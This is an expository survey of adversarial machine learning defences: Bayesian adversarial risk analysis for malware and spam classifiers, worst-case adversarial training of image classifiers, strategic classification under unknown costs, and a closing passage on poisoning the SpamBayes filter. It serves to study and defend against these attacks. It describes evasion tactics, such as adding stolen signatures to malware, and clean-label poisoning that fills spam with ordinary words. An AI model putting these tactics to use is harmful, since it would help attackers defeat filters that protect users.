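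Adversarial risk analysis does not assume common knowledge. Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* as taking one player's side and using only that player's beliefs. The defender sets a probability distribution for each thing they don't know about the attacker, such as what the attacker gains from a missed file and how likely the attacker thinks detection is. They then draw one value from each distribution, work out what an attacker with those values would do, and repeat this many times. If 700 of 1,000 simulated attackers disguise a file in a certain way, the defender gives that disguise a probability of 0.7. The defender then chooses the action with the highest expected utility against this distribution of attacks.

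### How this differs from an equilibrium

The simulated attacker responds to what they believe about the defender, which may be wrong, whereas in an equilibrium they would respond to the defender's actual strategy. The attacker doesn't have to be rational either. Banks and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns a one-in-three chance to each of three kinds of opponent: one who plays an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who plans against someone who doesn't think strategically. The analyst can simulate all three and mix the results.

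Banks and colleagues show that the two approaches recommend the same action when the attacker sees the defender's choice before moving and the defender uses the same prior in both. The attacker then doesn't need to guess the defender's choice, and each simulated attacker corresponds to one attacker type in the Bayesian game. The recommendations can differ in simultaneous games.

A malware author usually can't read the detector's rules, so the defender has to guess what the author believes about them. That belief may depend on what the author thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information to add, and using a prior there that favours no particular answer. They cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

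The general idea dates from 1982, when Kadane and Larkey, and separately Raiffa, proposed that a player should maximise expected utility given their own beliefs about the opponent. According to Banks and colleagues, these proposals included no procedure for arriving at those beliefs, and simulating the opponent's decision supplies one. The simulation still starts from the defender's judgement about the opponent, so errors in that judgement carry over into the forecast.

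### Working back to the original file

*Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) applies this to classifiers. Suppose a detector receives a file with features x′, which may be a disguised version of an original file x. The classifier was trained on undisguised files, so it is more reliable on x than on x′. The defender can't see x, but can estimate which originals probably led to x′ and average the classifier's outputs over them.

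An earlier version of the paper, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), calls the sampling method AB-ACRA. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) sets out the procedure for two classes, malicious and harmless:

1. Draw a possible original file x from a model of what undisguised files look like.
2. Draw a label for it, using the classifier's probabilities for x.
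3. If the label is harmless, leave the file alone. If it is malicious, draw the attacker's utilities and beliefs from the defender's prior.
4. Compute the change that this attacker would make, and apply it.
5. Compare the result with the file the detector received. Keep x if the two are close enough, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat until there are enough originals, then average the classifier's probabilities over them.

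In step 4, the attacker considers every permitted change a, including no change, and picks the one with the greatest

P(a)·U(caught, a) + [1 − P(a)]·U(missed, a)

where P(a) is the attacker's probability that the detector will catch the file after change a. The two utilities include the cost of making the change. Both P and U vary from draw to draw because the defender is unsure of them.

The originals that survive step 5 are a sample from p(x | x′), the distribution of originals given the file received. The defender then gives the file the label ŷ with the greatest expected utility:

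Σₓ Σ_y u(ŷ, y) · p(y | x) · p(x | x′)

where u(ŷ, y) is the defender's utility from answering ŷ when the truth is y. If all errors are equally bad, this means choosing the class with the highest average probability.

Statisticians call this kind of sampling approximate Bayesian computation. It doesn't require an explicit formula for p(x | x′), but it can waste many draws. With 76 yes-or-no features there are about 7.6 × 10²² possible files, so a simulated file will rarely match the received one exactly. The defender can accept near matches or compare only the most informative features. In a spam test with 54 words, *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* compared the 11 most informative words and collected 20 originals for each message.

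### A detector with two features

Consider a detector that records only whether a program connects to the internet and whether it has a digital signature from a software company. Its training set has 1,000 undisguised files, and 600 of them connect to the internet:

| Files that connect to the internet | Malicious | Harmless | Classifier's probability that such a file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
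| Unsigned | 360 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Signed | 20 | 180 | 0.1 |

A malware author can't remove the connection without breaking the program, but can add a stolen signature. The author gains 1 if the detector misses the file and 0 otherwise, and pays c for the signature. An unsigned file is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the author, while a signed one is worth 1 − 0.1 − c = 0.9 − c. The author therefore buys a signature if c is below 0.8. If the defender thinks c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, 80 per cent of the simulated authors buy one.

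Now a signed file that connects to the internet arrives. The plain classifier gives it a 0.1 probability of being malicious and lets it through. In 1,000 simulated draws, about 200 files had a signature from the start and another 288 (80 per cent of 360) acquired one. The average of the classifier's probabilities over these 488 originals is

(288 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.1) / 488 ≈ 0.57

so the defender blocks the file.

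The average is a little too low. An author who adds a signature is malicious by assumption, so all 288 altered files should count as malicious, but the classifier gives their originals only a 0.9 probability of being malicious. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018), which shares its title with Dalvi's 2004 paper, avoids this error with a method called ACRA. ACRA sums the probabilities of all the ways a malicious item could have ended up looking like the one received, and compares the total with the probability of a harmless item that looks the same. Here, it compares 20 + 288 = 308 malicious files with 180 harmless ones, so the probability that the file is malicious is 308/488, or about 0.63.

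Both rules block the file in this case, but they can disagree. If only half the malware authors would buy a signature, the averaging rule gives 0.48 and lets the file through, while ACRA's rule gives 0.53 and blocks it. The averaging rule has the practical advantage of working with any classifier that outputs probabilities, whereas ACRA needs a model of how common each combination of features is within each class.

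### The malware experiment

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* tests AB-ACRA on files described by 76 yes-or-no features and sorted into four classes. The classifier's accuracy was 0.68 on unaltered files and fell to 0.52 when a simulated attacker could change one feature of a file. With AB-ACRA, accuracy under the same attack was 0.66.

The experiment also included a defender who knew that attackers change files but not how they choose the changes. This defender treated every possible original file as equally likely and averaged over them. Accuracy was 0.52, the same as with no defence. Averaging over similar files therefore did nothing by itself, and the benefit came from predicting which changes an attacker would prefer.

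These figures come from the preprint, which appeared four years before the journal version. The test was also easy in one important respect, because the defender's prior was centred on the simulated attacker's true values. The defender was therefore uncertain about the attacker but right on average. Even without an attack, the classifier put nearly a third of the files in the wrong class.

### Spam, and what happens when the beliefs are wrong

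Naveiro and colleagues had tested ACRA on Spambase, the email collection that Guo and colleagues also used. They recorded which of 54 words appeared in each message and let the spammer add one word to make spam look legitimate. The spammer gained 5 if a message got through and lost 5 if it was blocked, and adding a word subtracted 0.5. As a worst case, they assumed the spammer also knew the probability that the filter would block each version of the message.

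They compared ACRA with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Over 100 random splits of the data, naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 0.761 under attack and missed half of the spam. ACRA's accuracy was 0.919, and it missed 17.7 per cent. Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add two words and tried two more collections of email:

| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, ACRA |
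|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 100% | 5.7% |

Two added words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes in two of the three collections.

ACRA even did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unattacked mail. Much of the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word takes the spammer so little effort that almost no spam should arrive unaltered. If a message looks exactly like undisguised spam, ACRA therefore gives little weight to the possibility that it is spam.

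ACRA's rule depends heavily on the attacker actually doing what the defender expects. In the malware example, suppose the defender is certain that every malware author buys a signature. The rule then treats an unsigned file that connects to the internet as harmless, because a malicious one would have been signed. If no author actually buys a signature, the defender lets through all 360 unsigned malicious files and blocks 180 harmless signed ones, making 540 errors in 600 files. The plain classifier would have made 60. Any confidence above about 89 per cent has the same effect as certainty. The averaging rule is safer here, since it still gives an unsigned file a 0.9 probability of being malicious and makes 220 errors.

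Naveiro and colleagues did test wrong beliefs, but of a milder kind. They varied the attacker's estimate of the chance that the filter would block a message, which they consider the hardest thing for the defender to assess. ACRA starts from r, the probability that the defender would give to the altered message being spam, and assumes that the attacker's estimate is somewhere near it. The defender represents this with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean r and variance

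k · min{ r²(1 − r)/(1 + r), r(1 − r)²/(2 − r) }

The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how unsure the defender is. The limit on the variance keeps the distribution from concentrating near 0 and 1, which would mean that the attacker was probably almost certain of one result or the other. With r = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.09.

In the first test, Naveiro and colleagues drew the attacker's actual estimates from a beta distribution around the value the defender assumed. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treated the assumed value as exactly right. When the attacker's estimates stayed close to that value, the two filters performed about equally well if k was small. A large k made ACRA worse, because the defender was allowing for more variation than there was. When the attacker's estimates were further from the assumed value, the game-theoretic filter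 became less accurate, but ACRA still performed well. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every combination they tried.

They anticipated the objection that this test favoured ACRA, since the attacker's errors had the same kind of distribution that ACRA assumed. In a second test, they instead added a random number to each estimate, drawn uniformly from a fixed range around zero. ACRA was again more robust than the game-theoretic filter, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87.

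In both tests, the attacker's estimates varied around the defender's guess. Naveiro and colleagues did not report a test in which the defender's guess was consistently wrong in one direction, for example about how much a delivered message was worth or whether the spammer would alter messages at all. An attacker with inaccurate estimates also chooses less effective words, so some attacks in these tests were presumably weaker than in the main experiment.

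The experiments also involved little uncertainty about what the attacker wanted. Naveiro and colleagues gave the defender a prior for the spammer's gain with a mean of 5, the true value, and a standard deviation of 0.1. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* fixes the attacker's utility at 1 for a missed item and 0 for a caught one, with no penalty for changes. The attacker's best move is then to minimise P(a), and only the attacker's beliefs remain uncertain. The framework can represent an attacker with unknown aims, but these spam experiments mostly test how well it handles uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs.

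### Simulating attacks during training

The original methods do most of their computation when an item arrives, which can make them slow. If an attacker can change one of 76 features, a received file has 77 possible originals, including itself. With up to two changes it has 2,927, and with no limit it has 7.6 × 10²². Naveiro and colleagues simulated 1,000 attackers for each possible original in their spam experiments. Sampling only half of the originals roughly doubled the speed for a typical message and lowered accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905. Sampling a tenth lowered it to 0.841, which was still better than naive Bayes.

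For large problems such as image recognition, Gallego and colleagues move the simulation into training. The classifier learns from attacked examples, so it doesn't have to infer the original version of each new item. This resembles adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on the most damaging change they can find to each example, but here the defender simulates a range of attacks by different attackers.

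*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* describes two sources of variety. One is the attack. Starting from a training example x₀ with label y, the simulated attacker repeatedly takes a small step that makes the correct answer look less likely, and adds random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(y | xₜ, β)) + noise

Here β denotes the classifier's parameters, ε is the step size, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how the log-probability of the correct label changes with each feature. This ε is unrelated to the contamination fraction. The defender can also vary the step size and the number of steps across simulated attackers.

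The other source of uncertainty is the attacker's ignorance of the classifier. Training also adds noise to β, which produces several slightly different classifiers, and the simulated attacks target these versions. Training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. To classify a new item, the defender averages the predictions of several versions (five in the spam experiment).

*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* uses a neural network that recognises handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. The network classified about 99 per cent of clean images correctly, but only about half after a simple attack changed the pixels slightly. According to the paper, training on varied attacks tends to produce more robust classifiers than ordinary adversarial training does.

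The faster method works only with classifiers whose output changes smoothly with their internal numbers, such as logistic regression and neural networks but not decision trees. Its noisy steps also require features that can change by small amounts. A word is either in an email or not, so the spam experiment left out the noisy steps and varied only the classifier under attack. The yes-or-no features in the malware test would present the same difficulty. A defender who changes their mind about the attackers also has to retrain the classifier, whereas with AB-ACRA they only have to change the prior.

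### Harmless files, several attackers and corrupted training data

All these experiments concern integrity attacks. Naveiro and colleagues say that ACRA could also cover attacks on harmless items. The defender would simulate changes to harmless items as well and add up all the ways a harmless item could have been changed into the one received. This doubles the strategic guesswork, because the defender also needs a prior for attackers who want harmless items blocked. It also wouldn't stop the merchant who targets a rival's order confirmations, because that merchant poisons the filter and never alters the confirmations.

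Handling several attackers is less difficult in principle. Banks and colleagues extend the simulation to any number of opponents by giving the defender a joint distribution over all the opponents' possible actions. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, they suggest treating the opponents' actions as independent of one another, given what the defender knows. This assumption would suit unrelated malware authors better than a gang that shares its tools. When the same attackers return, both Banks and colleagues and Naveiro and colleagues propose updating the prior based on the attackers' behavior, but they leave this to future work.

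Poisoning is a more serious problem. Naveiro and colleagues describe their training data as "unaltered by assumption" and list attacks on it as another possible extension. The defender uses this data to train the classifier, to model what undisguised files look like, and to estimate what the attacker believes about the detector. Corrupted data can therefore spoil the simulation of the attacker as well as the classifier.

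Suppose an attacker submits 220 harmless programs that have signatures and connect to the internet, and the defender correctly labels them harmless. This is clean-label poisoning with a contamination fraction of 220/1,220, or about 18 per cent. The training set now has 400 harmless signed files that connect to the internet. Even if the defender is certain that every malware author will buy a signature, ACRA's estimate is only 380 malicious files of this kind. Both ACRA and the averaging rule therefore let all such files through, whatever the defender believes about the price of a signature.

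## Image classifiers: preparing for the worst case

The defences against fraud and malware in the last two sections start from a probability distribution over what the attacker wants or believes. A worst-case, or minimax, defence does not need one. The defender specifies which changes an attacker could make to an input, then trains the classifier to withstand the most damaging of them. Much of the work on this defence concerns image classifiers, because researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier give wrong answers.

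### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the defence its usual form. The defender chooses a set S of changes δ that the attacker may make to a picture x. A common choice is every change that moves no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The defender then looks for the classifier parameters θ that give the lowest value of

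average over all examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label and L is the loss. Finding the maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and minimising the average is the defender's. Adversarial training works on both in turn:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and give each one a random change from S.
2. For each pixel, work out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss, and move the pixel a small step that way.
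3. If the total change now falls outside S, replace it with the nearest change inside S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust θ to lower the average loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels, and move on to the next batch.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Step 2 works like the simulated attacks in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, but without the random noise. Some earlier defenders took only one step per picture. According to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), that was not enough against attackers who took several. Extra steps slow training, since ten of them add ten rounds of gradient calculations for every batch.

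If the maximum loss is small for every picture, no change in S can fool the classifier. But nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, and PGD only searches for it. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and kept finding similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence that the search works, but it isn't proof. If the search misses the worst change, the classifier looks safer than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later researchers found to be weaker than first reported.

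In 2017, the best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attacks, but only 46 per cent of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR10 collection. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

The defender must also decide how large S should be. Suppose a classifier separates stop signs from other road signs by a single redness score. Out of 100 signs, 50 are stop signs that score 6, 40 are other signs that score 1, and 10 are other signs with red borders that score 5. The classifier labels a sign as a stop sign if its score is at or above a threshold, and an attacker can move any score up or down by a limited amount.

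| Largest change the defender prepares for | Best threshold | Errors under the worst attack | Errors when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | None (same answer for every sign) | 50 | 50 |

If the attacker can move scores by 2, a stop sign can drop to 4. Protecting the 50 stop signs then requires a threshold of 4 or lower, which misclassifies the 10 signs with red borders even when nobody attacks. If the attacker can move scores by 5, the classifier can do no better than give every sign the same answer. Preparing for too weak an attacker also causes errors. A defender who keeps the threshold at 5.5 makes 60 errors when the attacker can move scores by 2.

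### Unknown aims and unknown means

A defender who trains this way doesn't need to know which error the attacker wants. One attacker may want a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, and another may be satisfied with any mistake, but both fail if no change in S alters the classifier's answer. The defender still has to know which changes the attacker can make, because the training doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside S.

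Ignoring the attacker's aim can reduce accuracy. Suppose the defender knew that attackers only wanted other signs to be classified as stop signs, so that cars would brake for no reason. If the attackers could move scores by 2, a threshold of 5.5 would allow 10 errors under attack, the same number as a threshold of 3.5, but no errors without an attack.

An attacker's aim also helps determine what the attacker can do. A spammer can change almost anything in a message except the sales pitch, while a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's aims will therefore struggle to choose S.

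### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers had chosen S badly. They surveyed papers on defences against small changes, most of which handed the attacker a randomly chosen picture and limited how far its pixels could move. To find out who would attack under such rules, they sorted attackers by what each has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
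|---|---|
| Nothing | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| A certain kind of content or function | A spammer delivers an advertisement, or a malware author a working program |
| An innocent appearance | A banned person in disguise walks past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| The content of one particular item | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
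| A perfect likeness to one particular item | Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case |

Video pirates come closest to needing their changes to be small, but their viewers want the video and will tolerate cropping or a recording of someone's television screen. Spammers design image advertisements from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to.

The papers usually gave the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them over. A classifier that, like the one with the threshold of 3.5, resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often may therefore be a poor trade-off.

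They also object to measuring similarity by pixel values. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes many pixel values a great deal. S would therefore exclude many changes that people would hardly notice.

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle change can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who merely prefers a subtle change can still make an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

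One reply is that the min-max formula works with any S. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for broader definitions of similarity. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that adversarial training doesn't depend on how the defender generates the altered examples, which could come from a model of how human attackers behave. Vorobeychik agrees that the usual limits on pixel changes are highly stylised, and attributes the choice among them largely to convention. Maximising the classifier's error is also a stand-in for what attackers want, but in Vorobeychik's view it has been an effective way to make progress.

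This defends the training method but not the sets researchers had used with it. A defender who accepts the criticism still has to describe a set such as "every video in which viewers can follow this boxing match" precisely enough for a computer to search it, and nobody has a formula for that. Training on the small changes would still be useful if the resulting robustness carried over to other attacks, which researchers can test.

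### Attacks the defender did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how well image classifiers withstand attacks they were not trained against, using a test they call ImageNet-UA. Their real-world example is online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on earlier advertisements. They trained 48 networks to sort photographs into 100 categories. Each network was trained against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength and then tested against the others.

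Two of the eight attacks, L∞ and L₂, were the standard ones. L∞ limits the largest change to any pixel, and L₂ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The other six served as the unforeseen attacks. L₁ limits the sum of the absolute changes, Elastic warps the picture, JPEG alters its compressed form, Fog and Snow simulate weather, and Gabor covers the picture with patterned noise. The attacker chooses these changes deliberately rather than at random. In Snow, for instance, the attacker adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to push the network towards a particular wrong answer.

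Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each network with what a prepared defender could achieve. For attack A, they calculate

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies under A at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A itself)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its developers had known about the attack. The score covers six attack strengths because results at a single strength can mislead. For example, a network trained against L₂ attacks seemed to resist weak warping but failed against strong warping. The last column below averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

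| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against L∞ | Average score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against L∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against L∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against L₂, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Against both, L∞ size 8 and L₂ size 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

These scores are from 2019 and are a poor guide to how well today's networks would do, but the comparison between training methods is still informative. Training against larger L∞ changes improved the score against L∞ attacks but, beyond a certain size, lowered it against all other attacks. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have picked the network that did worse against attacks it wasn't trained on.

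Training against L₂ helped with every unforeseen attack except Fog. It helped even with warping and snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes. Robustness to small changes is therefore worth more than one would conclude from Gilmer and colleagues' argument alone. But the best average was only about half of what defenders could have achieved by knowing the attack in advance, and the training that produced it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points. The test also covers only some of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe. Each attack distorts a given photograph and leaves its subject in view, so none of them resembles a disguise, a spam image made from scratch or a stop sign lying on the ground.

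Training against several attacks at once is an obvious remedy, but it helped little in experiments by Kang and colleagues. They altered each picture in two ways and trained on whichever version had the greater loss. With L∞ and L₂, this doubled the computation and raised the best average score from 50.7 to 50.9. The second attack may have added little because the two are similar, but less similar pairs did no better. Training against L∞ and L₁ together gave worse protection against L₁ than training against L₁ alone at the same strength, and adding L∞ to Elastic also weakened the protection against warping. Each added attack enlarges S, and as in the road sign example, a larger S can force a classifier to give up accuracy. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also reports that adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training.

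Some methods gave a little protection without simulating an attacker. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the average score of one standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training another network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Adversarial training gave much higher scores, so defenders might reasonably prefer AugMix only if they expect few attacks.

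### People who adapt to a rule

In the image tests, the defender at least knows which changes to prepare for. In other settings, the changes people can make depend on how much money or effort they require, which the defender may not know. *Strategic classification* studies people who adapt to a rule that affects them, such as applicants for loans, jobs or university places. They need not be malicious, and an applicant who pays for test preparation may well deserve a place. Vorobeychik notes that the mathematics is nevertheless almost identical to that of evasion.

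*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers an institution that must choose its rule once. With repeated attempts, the institution could adjust its rule after seeing how people respond, but a financial regulator may not get a second attempt, and one bad round of a vaccination policy could do serious harm. In the paper's model, a person changes their features from x to x′ only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

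A small mistake about the cost can ruin such a rule. Suppose a loan is worth 20 to every applicant and raising a credit score by one point costs 1. Reliable borrowers start with a score of 101 and unreliable ones with 99. The bank sets the threshold at 120. Reliable borrowers pay 19 to reach it, while unreliable ones would have to pay 21 and don't try, so the bank makes no errors.

An error of about 10 per cent in the cost of a point makes the rule useless. If a point really costs 1.10, nobody will raise their score by more than about 18 points, so the reliable borrowers stop short of 120 and the bank rejects everyone. If a point costs 0.90, people will raise their scores by as much as 22 points, and the bank accepts everyone.

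Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that examples like this exist for any two different costs of the kind they study. For any q up to one half, there is a population in which a fraction q of people deserve acceptance and each cost has a perfect rule. Using the perfect rule for one cost when the other is true gives an error rate of q or 1 − q, depending on which cost is the true one.

A strict threshold can fail in lending because reliable borrowers also have to raise their scores to be accepted. If a bank overestimates how far applicants can raise their scores, it sets a threshold that no reliable borrower can reach and turns them all away. In a security setting, by contrast, a cautious defender might assume that changes are easy to make and set a strict threshold.

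These populations are chosen to make the mistake as damaging as possible, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a gentler case, in which the two groups are equally large and their features follow overlapping bell curves. Let m be the distance from the middle of either group to the boundary between them, and e the mistake in predicting how far people will move, both measured in standard deviations. The increase in the error rate is

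Φ(m) − ½[Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With m = 2, the best rule has an error rate of 2.3 per cent. A mistake of e = 1 raises it to 8 per cent, and e = 2 raises it to 25 per cent.

Even a tiny mistake about a cost can make e large if the feature is cheap to change. Suppose a rule gives feature j the weight wⱼ and a unit of that feature costs kⱼ. With the usual straight-line measure of distance, the most that anyone will raise their score is

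u · √(Σ wⱼ²/kⱼ²)

where u is what acceptance is worth. If a unit costs 0.05 and not 0.10, people can move that feature twice as far. The same mistake of 0.05 about a feature that costs 1.00 changes the distance by only about 5 per cent. Mistakes also add up across features, and in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's calculations the extra error grew rapidly with the number of features.

Their solution is to state a set C of plausible costs and choose the rule whose greatest loss over C is lowest. With labels y of +1 for people who deserve acceptance and −1 for the rest, they measure the loss on each person as

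max{0, 1 − y(w·x + M)}

where M is the most that anyone will raise their score under a given cost. The cost enters only through M, so the defender can find the worst cost by searching over one number instead of every combination of feature costs. They then prove that, with high probability, the rule's error rate under any cost in C is at most the lowest worst-case loss that a linear rule can achieve, including a penalty on large weights, plus terms that shrink as the amount of training and the number of examples grow.

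The guarantee can still be weak, because even the best single rule for all the costs in C may be a bad one. In the loan example, no threshold works for costs of both 0.90 and 1.10 when the groups start at 99 and 101. If they started at 95 and 105, a threshold of 120 would separate them perfectly at any cost between those two.

The method also requires that the true cost be in C, that people respond rationally, and that the designer have a good idea of how much they would spend to be accepted. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture, but do not prove, that a true cost slightly outside C would do only limited damage. Their work is entirely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how large C would have to be for a real bank.

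### How much pessimism costs

Researchers have often criticised worst-case defences as too pessimistic. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues tested this by building support vector machines around two different sets of allowed changes (*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, 2012).

In the *free-range* model, an attacker can move a malicious item's features almost anywhere. If feature j has the value xⱼ and can lie between minⱼ and maxⱼ, the change δⱼ has to satisfy

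C_f (minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f (maxⱼ − xⱼ)

where C_f runs from 0 (no attack) to 1 (any possible value). In the *restrained* model, the attacker moves the item towards a typical harmless one, with value tⱼ, and doesn't go all the way because the item would lose its malicious value. A fraudster who spends as little as an honest customer steals very little. The limit is

|δⱼ| ≤ C_ξ · (1 − C_δ · |tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)) · |tⱼ − xⱼ|

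Raising C_ξ or lowering C_δ lets a restrained attacker make larger changes. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 10, a malicious item has the value 1 and a typical harmless one has 3. With C_f = 0.5, a free-range attacker can choose any value from 0.5 to 5.5. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, a restrained attacker can only raise the value, to at most 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues tried both models on the Spambase emails and on a collection of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam. They simulated attacks by moving each malicious item part of the way towards a randomly chosen harmless one. The table gives the accuracy with no attack and with attacks that moved the malicious items halfway.

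| Classifier | Email, no attack | Email, halfway | Web pages, no attack | Web pages, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.874 | 0.644 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.727 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Restrained, middle setting (0.5) | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.772 |
| Restrained, most aggressive setting | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.822 | 0.749 |

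Extreme pessimism lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on unattacked email and 27 on unattacked web pages. The most pessimistic free-range classifier's accuracy on web pages stayed at 0.606 however strong the attack was, which suggests that it gave every page the same answer, as in the last row of the road-sign example. The restrained classifiers did much better. Zhou and colleagues write that these classifiers lost no accuracy on unattacked web pages, but in their own figures the loss is about five points at the most aggressive setting.

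It is therefore fair to call a defender pessimistic for allowing every possible change, but much less fair if the defender considers what an attacker would be willing to give up. The second defender has to know something about the attacker's aims, though less than they would need to specify a prior. In a later survey, Zhou and colleagues call the restrained model the more realistic of the two because it penalises irrational changes.

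The test favoured the restrained model in one respect, because the simulated attackers moved their items towards harmless ones, as that model assumes. An attacker might instead find an unusual combination of features that the classifier happened to accept, even though it didn't resemble anything harmless. That attack would fall outside the restrained set but possibly inside the free-range one.

To choose the settings, Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from attacks that experts consider plausible and then preparing for stronger ones until accuracy begins to fall. Both the accuracy check and the training need correctly labelled data. A wrong label can do more damage in worst-case training than in ordinary training. If someone labels a plain road sign with a redness score of 1 as a stop sign, and the defender prepares for changes of up to 2, the training pushes the classifier to classify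 everything with a score up to 3 as a stop sign.

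## Spam filters trained on strangers' mail: removing harmful examples

The defences in the last three sections rely on clean training data. People who run spam filters can't count on it, because they have to keep retraining on mail from strangers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this retraining to make a popular filter useless, even if every training message was labelled correctly.

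### How SpamBayes scores a message

The filter was SpamBayes, a program that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. It learns from messages labelled as spam or honest, and gives each word w a score:

P(w) = S(w) / [S(w) + H(w)]

Here S(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and H(w) is the share of honest messages that do. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a word that occurs only in honest mail scores 0. Because a few occurrences are weak evidence, SpamBayes mixes this score with a starting value x:

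f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word and s is the weight of the starting value.

SpamBayes classifies a new message using up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent evidence. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as honest and one that scores above 0.9 counts as spam. Anything in between is marked "unsure" and the user has to check it by hand, so an honest message marked unsure is nearly as much trouble as one marked as spam.

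### Correctly labelled spam that blocks honest mail

The merchant in the first section got a rival's mail blocked by sending spam full of the rival's name and products. An attacker can get honest mail in general blocked by filling spam with ordinary words. Recipients correctly label these messages as spam, so this is clean-label poisoning, and the words' spam scores rise when the filter is next retrained.

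Rare words change the most. Suppose the training set has 5,000 honest messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all the words below. Leaving out the starting value, the scores change as follows:

| Word | Honest messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "turbine" | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
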